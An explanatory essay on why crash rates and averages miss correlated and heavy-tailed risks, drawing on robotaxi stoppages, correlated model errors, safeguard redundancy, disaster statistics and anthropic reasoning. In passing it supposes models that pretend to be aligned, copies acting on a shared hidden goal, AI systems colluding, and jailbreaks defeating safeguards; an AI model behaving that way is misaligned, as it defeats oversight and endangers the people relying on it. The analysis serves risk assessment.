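The third event followed the fireworks of July 4, 2026. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymos stalled in the traffic jam near the Golden Gate Bridge, and that several ran out of charge and had to wait for tow trucks. One resident said he sat in traffic for two hours. One Waymo caught fire elsewhere in the city after driving over a lit firework. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in a registry of such cases, lists no reported injuries. The cause looks more ordinary than in Wuhan, since cars stuck in the same jam tend to run down their batteries at around the same time.

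### Why crash rates miss these events

A stopped car drives no miles and usually hits nobody, and a crash count doesn't include a patient waiting for a delayed ambulance.

Even when a mass stoppage causes crashes, they barely change a crash rate averaged over a service's total mileage. In November 2026 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that robotaxis were roughly ten times safer than human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Apollo Go had by then driven more than 390 million kilometers. If the Wuhan stoppage led to, say, five rear-end crashes, it added about 0.013 crashes per million kilometers to the service's lifetime rate, or around half a percent of the human crash rate in the IIHS comparison. Li could therefore be right about the average despite the stoppage.

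Governments reacted to these events much more strongly than one would expect from the crash rates. China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars after Wuhan, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). A draft national standard completed in June would require cars to cope on their own when they lose their connection or remote help fails. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that after July 4, the city's mayor asked the state for rules on how robotaxis should operate during major events and emergencies.

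A more useful statistic for this kind of risk would be the largest share of a fleet that has stopped at one time, and for how long. California already collects data on stoppages. Waymo voluntarily released the December totals but still claims confidentiality for the rest, and the city says it can't plan properly for the next emergency without the locations and durations. The city also argues that planning requirements should grow with the fleet because the systemic risk does. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and a company that manages each car separately may struggle to work out which one to move first.

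### Millions of copies of one model

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. To serve millions of users, the developer runs many copies of the same file. These copies have more in common than the cars in a fleet, because each car has its own tires and brakes.

The copies don't all fail together, because they receive different inputs. A model might get one arithmetic question in fifty wrong, with the errors scattered over millions of unrelated conversations. A billion conversations are an enormous sample for measuring that error rate, but they may provide almost no evidence about a flaw whose trigger has not yet appeared. Once someone finds an input that gets around a model's safeguards, people can share it within hours and use it on other copies. Copies that share a hidden goal might also act on it at the same time.

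Using models from several developers should help, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

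The finding is about mistakes on test questions, and dangerous behavior might be either more correlated or less. Still, it is evidence against assuming that two good models from different companies fail independently.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims at once from one AI provider's mistake.

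The arithmetic for an insurer is the same as for the two fleets. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year, expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than about $130 million. If instead all the customers rely on one AI model, which has a 1% chance of a fault that hits them all, the expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer will owe either nothing or $10 billion. It could go many years without a claim and learn very little about what premium to charge.

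Insurers' requests for permission to exclude such a loss are weak evidence that it is likely, because an insurer risks little by asking. But the requests suggest that insurers doubt they can spread the loss across policyholders.

### The outages of November 2026

Systems can also fail together because the people who run them respond to the same pressure. This may have happened in the United States in mid-November 2026. Within a week, a Microsoft 365 outage disrupted email for millions of people, the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide, Chase customers had trouble accessing their money, a classified network at the National Security Agency went down, and Apple's payment service failed.

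Bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed patches had caused the bank and NSA outages, according to three unnamed people cited by The Washington Sun. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays their account. AI models had found security flaws in the organizations' systems, and staff hurried to fix the flaws before attackers with similar models could exploit them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the outages to botched patches.

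The volume of fixes makes this plausible. Microsoft's update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors for patching, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff have too many updates to test each one fully.

Administration officials say that the outages were not connected, and have ruled out a coordinated attack. They could be right that no single fault or attacker linked the outages, and the patching explanation could also be right, because twenty banks that each install an untested fix in the same week will have more outages that week, even if every fix is different. But the public evidence for this explanation is thin, coming from three anonymous sources and a senator's office. Large organizations also have outages in ordinary weeks,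 so some of the cluster may be due to chance, or to the extra attention reporters give to an outage that closely follows another.

If the explanation holds, it is a problem for anyone who expects separate organizations to fail independently. Banks keep their systems separate partly so that one bank's trouble doesn't spread to another. If they all start using a new tool in the same month, they can lose some of that separation.

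### Safeguards that fail together

AI developers generally accept that no single safety technique is reliable enough, so they use several, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this defense in depth. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together only one time in ten billion, but if they always coincide, the system fails one time in ten, as it would with a single safeguard.

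Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that defeats all of them. The rest are independent. If each of two safeguards fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two safeguards each fail one time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in a million. If 10% of each safeguard's failures instead come from a shared cause that disables both, that cause alone makes both fail one time in 10,000. Independent failures that happen to coincide add less than one in a million. The pair therefore fails about one time in 10,000, roughly a hundred times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

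A third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce that risk by less than 1%, because the common cause defeats it too. Halving β would cut the risk roughly in half. A developer with a limited budget may therefore do better by finding out what its existing safeguards have in common than by adding another one.

In a small example from San Francisco's power cut, one surge in demand strained two forms of help that might have looked independent on an ordinary day. When a Waymo got stuck at a dark signal, a remote worker was supposed to help it, and if that failed, police and firefighters could call a special hotline. Waymo later told a city hearing that the surge in requests for remote help had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that evening and spent more than two and a half hours on those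 calls, mostly on hold.

The value of β for AI safeguards is mostly unknown. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured something similar for image recognition. They trained pairs of small neural networks to recognize handwritten letters or simple pictures, and checked how often both were wrong about the same image. When the two networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for pictures. With entirely separate training images, the correlations were still about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference.

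For two networks that each fail with a small probability p, Gottschalk and colleagues' formula gives a joint failure probability of about ρp + p², much like the beta-factor model. With a correlation ρ of 0.6, the second network prevents only about 40% of the first one's failures. These networks were tiny by current standards and the tasks were easy, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to modern systems.

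Suppose a developer wants to show that a pair of networks fails together less than once in a million times. Testing the pair directly would take about 3 million trials without a joint failure. If the networks were independent, the developer would only need to show that each fails less than once in 1,000 times, which would take about 3,700 trials of each without a failure. But the developer would also have to show that the correlation between their failures is below 0.001, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about 3 million trials. So establishing independence by testing takes about as many trials as testing the pair directly. To rely on the smaller number of trials, a developer needs some other reason to believe that the safeguards fail separately, such as knowing how each of them works.

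Dung and Mai try to supply reasons of this kind for AI. They took seven techniques for aligning AI, meaning methods for making a model behave as people intend, and asked which of seven conditions might defeat each one:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing to pay.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
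- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- What a model learns from alignment training carries over dangerously to new situations.

The counts below come from their summary table.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
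|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the good ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty | 2 |
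| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |

The top three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share five weaknesses, so a company that combined all three would have much less protection than the number of techniques suggests. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. According to Dung and Mai, the only condition that would defeat both is dangerous generalization from alignment training, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model or that the two can be combined.

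The table records the judgment of two researchers who call their analysis exploratory, and contains no experimental results. Some of the entries are debatable. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as susceptible to neither deception nor collusion, but according to the discussion it may be prone to either. Two techniques that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail at the same time. Early deception might defeat human feedback nine times out of ten and representation engineering one time in ten, and the table would look the same. Developers therefore can't get a value for β from the table, but they can use it to see which combinations to be suspicious of.

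### Restoring some independence

Engineers can reduce correlation, for example by staggering updates. If the company with the shared-fault fleet sent each release to 1% of its cars first, and the fault appeared there, about three people would die instead of 333. The company could then withdraw the release.

Staggering a release catches only faults that appear during the trial period. A release that can't handle a citywide power cut might run without trouble for months on the first 1% of cars, and then on all of them, until the power fails. Companies are also under pressure not to stagger security patches, because waiting two weeks to see whether a fix is safe leaves the rest of their systems open to attack.

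Software diversity helps even more. Suppose the shared-fault company divided its cars among ten independently written systems, each with a monthly release and the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault. It would still expect four deaths a year, but a bad release would kill about 33 people instead of 333. The company would also make 120 releases a year instead of twelve, so it would reach the 3,000 clean releases in 25 years instead of 250.

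That is an improvement if the ten systems are independent and each is at least as safe as the original. Both conditions are hard to meet. Engineers who went to the same universities and train their systems on similar data may make the same mistakes. When Gottschalk and colleagues trained their networks to make different errors, they could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to deliver the savings that independence would allow. For AI safeguards, the equivalent might be to combine a monitor that reads a model's output with a limit on what the model can physically access, since the two depend on different things.

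Whether diversity helps depends on how many failures it takes to cause the harm. If several safeguards must all fail before a catastrophe happens, it is better if they have little in common. But diversity can increase the risk when one failure is enough. Suppose ten companies each release an independent model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping a terrorist build a contagious weapon. The chance that at least one of them does is about 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 if all ten had used the same model.

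## Losses too large for an average to capture

Even independent failures can mislead an analyst if a few of them do far more harm than the rest. A rate measures only how often events happen, so the analyst multiplies it by the average harm per event to estimate expected harm. For some kinds of loss, the recorded average is likely to be much too low, even after thousands of events.

### How an average settles, or fails to

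Suppose a city has records of 10,000 crashes, which hurt 1.4 people each on average. If a coach then crashes and hurts 60 people, the average rises by only 0.006, and no single crash could move it much further. The error in such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of crashes, so four times as many crashes would halve the error.

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if a few rare, very large events make up much of the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x times the smallest possible loss is

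x^(−α)

The exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the average loss is α/(α − 1) times the smallest, which for an exponent of 1.1 is 11. Yet half of all losses are less than 1.9 times the smallest, so most of the average has to come from somewhere else. The share that comes from the rarest fraction p of events is

p^((α − 1)/α)

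In an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, each equal increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The largest fraction p of events then accounts for a share p(1 + ln(1/p)) of the expected total loss.

| Events rarer than | Size in the Pareto case (smallest loss = 1) | Share of the Pareto average | Share of the exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 66 | 66% | 5.6% |
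| 1 in 10,000 | over 4,300 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | over 285,000 | 28% | 0.0015% |

A record of 5,000 Pareto events has a 61% chance of containing none of the events that supply that 43%. A typical record of this length has an average of just under 7, while the true average is 11. About ten in eleven such records fall below the true average, and the rest exceed it, sometimes by a lot, since a single one-in-a-million event would add at least 57 to a record's average.

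Collecting more data reduces the error very slowly. With an exponent of 1.1, the error shrinks with the eleventh root of the number of events, so halving it takes 2,048 times as many events. Reducing the typical shortfall to 10% would take more than ten billion events.

The number of observations needed for a stable average depends heavily on the exponent. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that an analyst needs 737 observations from a one-sided heavy-tailed distribution with an exponent of 1.5 to get an average as stable as 30 observations from a bell curve would give. At an exponent of 1.25, the analyst needs about 1.9 million.

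A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or below has no finite average, and the sample average tends to keep rising as more data come in. Insurers normally rely on pooling many independent risks, but pooling doesn't work for losses like these. Klar (2023), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that holding shares in several independent losses of this kind is riskier than holding one loss of the same total size.

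### What nuclear accidents have cost

Researchers have estimated exponents below 1 from real losses. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents and incidents in the nuclear power industry between 1946 and 2014. They counted any event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of property damage. The cost of each event included cleanup, evacuation, lost output and court claims, plus $6 million for each death.

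An earlier version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* estimated an exponent of about 0.55 for the 59 events since 1980 that cost more than $20 million. Fukushima made up about 60% of the total cost of all 174 events. In the 2017 journal version, which uses revised data, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

Meanwhile, the rate of costly events per reactor fell from the 1970s on, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl. The median cost of such an event fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward, though some of that fall may only reflect operators starting to report more small events. Anyone who judged the industry by the rate or median cost of its accidents would have concluded that it was getting steadily safer, even though its two most expensive accidents happened during the same period.

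The expected yearly cost of nuclear accidents depends mostly on the largest possible loss, which isn't in the accident record. Wheatley and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if one could be ten times as bad. They found no sign of a maximum in the data, and they note that some reactors are fairly close to New York and Zurich.

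There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Two accidents dominate the total, and the researchers found many of the others through press reports and similar sources in English. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), a summary by the same three researchers, acknowledges that most of the reactors are old designs and that the forecasts leave out any improvements since Fukushima. The forecasts also changed between versions, from a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years in the 2015 version to the same chance within 60 to 150 years in the 2017 version.

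Some nuclear experts object to this kind of analysis because every major accident leads to new safety measures, so the next one happens at a different kind of plant. This is another example of the stationarity problem. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their customers learn from accidents. Klar later reanalyzed the enlarged set of 216 events with a method that works even when the average is infinite. The results were unstable, as expected with such a small sample, but an infinite average still looked very likely.

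### Epidemics and wars

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. From the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000, they estimated a tail parameter of 1.62, or a tail exponent of about 0.62.

An infinite average is impossible here, because an epidemic can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale. If L is the smallest death toll they consider and H is the world's population, they replace each death toll Y with

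L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

The transformation barely changes the death toll of any epidemic on record, but its result grows without limit as the toll approaches the maximum possible. Fitting a Pareto tail to the transformed tolls and then converting back gives a finite average, called the "shadow mean," that takes this maximum into account. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. For all the epidemics together, it is about 7 million instead of 4.9 million.

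The estimate of the exponent is rough, with a standard error of 0.52 and a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.7. The data therefore don't rule out a tail with a finite average, even without considering the size of the population.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, questioned whether the tail is Pareto at all. He fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, to the same 72 death tolls. The log-normal, which always has a finite average, fitted well. When Corral simulated 72 epidemics from it, the results looked like the real ones on every test that Cirillo and Taleb had used. The Pareto exponent also kept rising as he restricted the data to larger epidemics, which is what a log-normal would produce. The Pareto fitted about as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

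Corral is probably right that the data can't distinguish the two curves, but his alternative, the log-normal, isn't reassuring. With his fitted values, and excluding epidemics larger than the world's population, its average is about 11 million deaths per epidemic. That is more than twice the average in the record and higher than Cirillo and Taleb's estimate. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, notes that a log-normal with a wide enough spread behaves in practice much like a Pareto distribution.

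Wars provide more data. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each. They estimated an exponent of about 0.67, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.57 to 0.80, and a shadow mean at least 1.6 times the recorded average.

The historical figures are unreliable. Estimates of deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million, and historians often combine generations of fighting, such as the Mongol conquests, into a single "war." To test how much this matters, Cirillo and Taleb re-estimated the exponent 100,000 times, each time randomly dropping up to a tenth of the larger conflicts. The exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the trials.

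The war data also suggest how long a quiet period must last before it is good evidence that the risk has fallen. Wars with at least 5 million casualties came about 93 years apart on average, so the relative peace among the great powers since 1945 could be luck. Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate analysis of wars between states. It would take nearly another 100 years of peace to tell whether the risk has fallen.

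### Limits on group risk

A chemical plant may pose a tiny risk to each of its neighbors and still be able to kill a thousand of them in one explosion. Safety regulators in some countries therefore set separate limits on individual risk and group risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a particular person dies. The Dutch environment ministry's *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen* defines group risk, also called societal risk, as the risk that a group of a given size dies in a single accident.

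Engineers plot group risk as a curve of frequency against severity. In nuclear safety, this is called a Farmer curve, after the British reactor-safety specialist F. R. Farmer. When severity is measured in deaths, it is usually called an FN-curve, and it shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, for each number N.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses one point on such a curve. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, an HSE report, sets the limit for individual risk to the public at 1 in 10,000 a year, above which the risk is unacceptable. For an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site, an estimated frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year is intolerable. HSE based the second figure on a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk government ministers had judged barely tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that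 its criteria may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

If someone applied the HSE group limit anyway to the shared-fault robotaxi fleet described earlier, the fleet would exceed it sixtyfold. The limit would not cover the ordinary fleet, which has the same four expected deaths a year, because its deaths happen one at a time.

The Netherlands uses a whole line instead of a point. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people at an industrial site should stay below

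10^(−3) / N²

An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times rarer. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people, and another has a 1 in 20 million chance of one that kills 1,000. Both have the same expected deaths, one every 20,000 years. The limit for 10 deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year, so the first plant is within it. The limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in a billion a year, and the second plant's risk is fifty times higher.

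The Dutch line is a reference for local authorities, who can allow a plant to exceed it if they give reasons. The square in the formula is a value judgment, which TU Delft attributes to the public's aversion to large accidents. Someone who thinks a thousand deaths are equally bad whether they happen in one accident or many would use N instead of N². But there is a case for the stricter line even without that aversion, because estimates of very rare accidents are the least reliable and need the widest margin.

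On a graph with logarithmic scales, a Pareto tail is a straight line whose steepness is its exponent. The Dutch limit has a steepness of 2, so any tail with a lower exponent will cross it at some number of deaths unless something caps the losses first. For example, a facility that has a fatal accident once in a million years, with an exponent of 0.6, is forty times below the limit at 10 deaths. Its line crosses the limit at about 140 deaths and gets further above it as the number of deaths increases.

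Such a limit still requires an estimate of how often large accidents happen. Engineers usually calculate this from a model of the plant. Wheatley and colleagues complain that the resulting curves for nuclear power have thin tails, which are hard to reconcile with Chernobyl and Fukushima.

### Does the size of the population solve the problem?

An obvious objection is that real losses have a ceiling. Nothing can kill more than about 8 billion people, so every average is finite, and in principle we could estimate it from a long enough record.

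A cap of 8 billion deaths is too high to make the record of events any more informative about the average loss. If the smallest loss is one death and the exponent is 1.1, the cap lowers the true average from 11 deaths per event to about 10, but the typical record of 5,000 events still averages just under 7. With an exponent of 0.6, the cap lowers the true average from infinity to about 23,000, but the typical record of 5,000 events averages a little over 1,000.

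### When nobody knows the tail

A stronger objection is that nobody has enough data to estimate the tail of AI losses. This is true, and even a lot of data might not settle it. Klar examined 2,167 large fire insurance claims from Denmark, a far better record than anyone has for AI catastrophes. His estimates of the tail exponent ranged from about 1.1 to 1.8, depending on the minimum claim size he included. At 1.1, events rarer than 1 in 10,000 account for 43% of the average loss, and at 1.8 they account for less than 2%.

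One enormous loss can show that a distribution of losses has a heavy tail, but a record without one can't show that the tail is thin. Taleb cites Argentina's stock market, which fell so far on August 12, 2019 that this one day was enough to change the estimate of its tail.

An analyst who refuses to assume any particular tail can still work out how much the record leaves open. Suppose there have been N independent incidents, none of them above a certain size. By the 3/N rule, at 95% confidence, up to 3 in every N future incidents could be larger than that. If the worst possible incident kills M people, the missing part of the average could be as much as

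3M/N

deaths per incident. For car crashes, with 10,000 incidents and a worst case of 60 deaths, this is 0.018, which hardly matters. For a system that could kill everyone, 10,000 incidents leave room for 2.4 million deaths per incident. Getting that below one death would take 24 billion incidents. These figures are the most that the record allows and not a forecast, since the true number could easily be close to zero. But a developer who wants to use the record as evidence of safety has to rule the larger numbers out, and the record can't do it.

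The developer may find it easier to reduce M in the formula than to increase N. We know that a car crash can't kill thousands of people because of how cars are built and how many people they hold, not because of crash statistics. An AI system that can only sort a company's invoices has a similar limit, and its developer could argue for that limit without waiting for any incidents. The argument is much harder to make for a general-purpose model that millions of people can use for purposes the developer never thought of.

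This difficulty applies only to systems for which nobody can give a physical reason why an accident must stay small. Most inventions come with such a reason, so the unknown tail of possible losses doesn't matter for them. The reasoning is therefore not a case against all new technology, even though new technology never has a long record.

Even for those systems, the tail may not be completely unknown, because some AI catastrophes would involve a hazard that has its own history. If a model helped someone release a contagious pathogen, as in OpenAI's scenario, the deaths would come from an epidemic. Natural epidemics suggest a tail so heavy that the average recorded death toll is too low, whichever of the two disputed curves is right. Someone designing a pathogen to kill could make the tail heavier still, and there is no way to estimate how much heavier from the historical record.

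## Events that leave no record and no second attempt

Even the worst epidemics and wars on record left survivors who could count the dead and prepare for the next one. Much of the safety of cars and aircraft comes from this kind of preparation, but after a one-shot catastrophe there would be no next time to prepare for.

### How accidents make flying safer

The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and three Comets soon broke up in the air. Repeated flights had weakened the metal of the pressurized cabin. De Havilland strengthened the cabin and its windows, and the accident rate fell, as Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, an essay on the risks of powerful technology. He estimates that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fifty-fold over the past 50 years. (Many people still blame the crashes on the Comet's square windows, as Nielsen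 himself did until a reader corrected him.)

Suppose an aircraft type has ten hidden faults, each of which will eventually cause a crash. If engineers find and fix each fault after its first crash, all ten faults will be gone after ten crashes. Automated cars can improve even faster, because one software update can correct a fault across the whole fleet. But if the first crash ended the world, nobody would be left to find the other nine faults.

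People don't always fix a problem after it causes harm. Nielsen thinks companies do this well when customers feel the harm quickly and can see its source, as in aviation. Asbestos and cigarettes kept killing people for decades because the harm took so long to appear, but enough people survived to work out what had gone wrong.

Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that people cannot learn to manage some dangers through experience. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. He listed car accidents and Chernobyl among the hazards that people have learned to handle by trial and error, but wrote that with existential risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before anything had happened.

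### What an empty record can show

Until a one-time catastrophe happens, the number of past cases is zero, whether the risk is negligible or the risk is large and the world has been lucky.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) compare people who are reassured by a record without disasters to someone who thinks Russian roulette is safe because the gun didn't go off last time. They point out that a claim of safety needs a large sample to support it, but a single disaster is enough to refute it.

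Surviving a round of Russian roulette is still some evidence that the gun is empty. Suppose a revolver with six chambers is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet, and the player spins the cylinder before each pull of the trigger. After one harmless pull, the probability that the gun is loaded falls from 50% to 45%, and after ten it is 14%. A smaller risk takes longer to distinguish from no risk. If the gun had 1,000 chambers, ten harmless pulls would reduce the probability only to 49.7%.

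If no car crashes have occurred, the record gives only an upper limit on the crash rate, but an analyst can keep counting until some occur. For a one-time catastrophe, the analyst never has more than that upper limit and must rely on prior belief for the rest of the estimate.

### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think that an empty record is worth even less than this when the event would have killed everyone who might have examined the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, make the argument about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. It has three premises:

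1. Scientists estimate how often these disasters happen largely from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash.
2. Only a planet whose past disasters left room for intelligent life has anyone on it to look for traces.
3. Such planets will, on average, have had fewer disasters than the underlying chances would produce, especially disasters of the deadliest kind.

Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who estimate the chance of a catastrophe from how often it appears in their own planet's record will underestimate it. They call the part of history that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow".

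In their example, a giant eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also still be living on the 500 planets without an eruption, for a total of 550 inhabited planets. Only 50 of these, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past, so the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors observe.

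This factor is larger for deadlier events. If an event would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say that we should have no confidence in an estimate based on history. They apply this to the fear that a particle collider could trigger a reaction that destroys the Earth. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with far greater energy for about 4.5 billion years without triggering such a reaction. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could have observed any other outcome.

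In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that this is a mistake. He accepts that survivors see fewer eruptions than the underlying chances would produce. But he argues that survivors need to work out the chance from the frequency they have found, whereas 5.5 is the frequency they should expect to find if they already know that the chance is 50%.

Suppose people look back over eleven million-year periods and find one eruption, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among planets where life survived, this record is about four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2. Ćirković and colleagues describe this effect correctly. But life would survive all eleven periods only 0.14% of the time if the chance is 1 in 2, compared with 39% if it is 1 in 11, so the fact that life survived favors the lower chance by about 280 to 1.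 Together, the two effects favor 1 in 11, which is also the frequency in the record, by about 72 to 1.

The dispute is over an unstated fourth premise, that people should not count their own survival as evidence because they could not have observed anything else. Thomas gives an example where something like this holds. If a researcher looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns nothing about the diet from their long lives, because he would have found some centenarians whether or not the diet helped. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

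To show that humanity's situation isn't like the search for centenarians, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. She sees that life on Earth has survived for a long time and concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows all the same facts about its history. The only difference is that each knows which of the two they are, and it is hard to see why that should change anyone's estimate of how common fatal eruptions are.

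Thomas treats an eruption like a coin toss, which he acknowledges is controversial. Unlike most coin tosses, an eruption affects how many people will ever live, and that difference matters on some views about what we learn from finding out who we are. But it would affect Jill's estimate as well as Jack's, so it wouldn't support the claim that Jack's is biased because an eruption could have prevented his existence.

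Thomas's argument seems stronger, but it offers little reassurance about new technology. He discusses a 2019 study in which Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall assume that humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times as likely with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million as with one of 7 in 100,000. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and our surviving them that long is only 1.006 times as likely if they pose the lower risk rather than the higher one. Advanced AI has existed for only a few years, so although survival counts as evidence, as Thomas says, it is very weak evidence about a risk this small.

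### Small risks taken repeatedly

Each time the world takes a risk of ruin, it has to survive before it can take the next one. If the chance of ruin is p each time, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of ruin at some point in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Risk per release | After 10 releases | After 100 releases | After 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
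| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the total risk below 1% over 100 releases, a developer would therefore have to keep the risk of each below about 1 in 10,000.

An average can hide this accumulation. Suppose that each release of some technology makes a world 5% richer but has a 1% chance of destroying it. If 100 worlds each make one release, about 99 survive, and average wealth rises by about 4%, even counting a destroyed world as having none. If each world makes 100 releases, average wealth across all of them rises 48-fold, but only because the survivors are more than 130 times richer than when they started. About 63 of the 100 worlds have been destroyed. Humanity has only one world, and after 100 such releases it would probably have been destroyed.

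A city with robotaxis can rely on the average accident rate because thousands of cars drive at the same time, and when one crashes the others keep going.

The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because it assumes an independent chance of ruin each time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as an existential risk given what people knew then, although it later turned out to be impossible. Suppose a physicist had put the probability at 1%. That figure would have expressed doubt about the laws of physics, which are the same for every bomb. If one bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, another of the same kind could not either, so the risk from 100 tests would still have been 1%, not the 63% the formula gives.

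AI releases probably carry some risks that they share and some that are new each time. A doubt about whether a training method gives models hidden goals may apply to every model trained that way. A doubt about who will get access to the next model, and what they will do with it, comes up again with each release. If the total doubt is 1% per release, the risk over 100 releases could be anywhere from 1% to 63%, depending on how much of the doubt is shared across releases.

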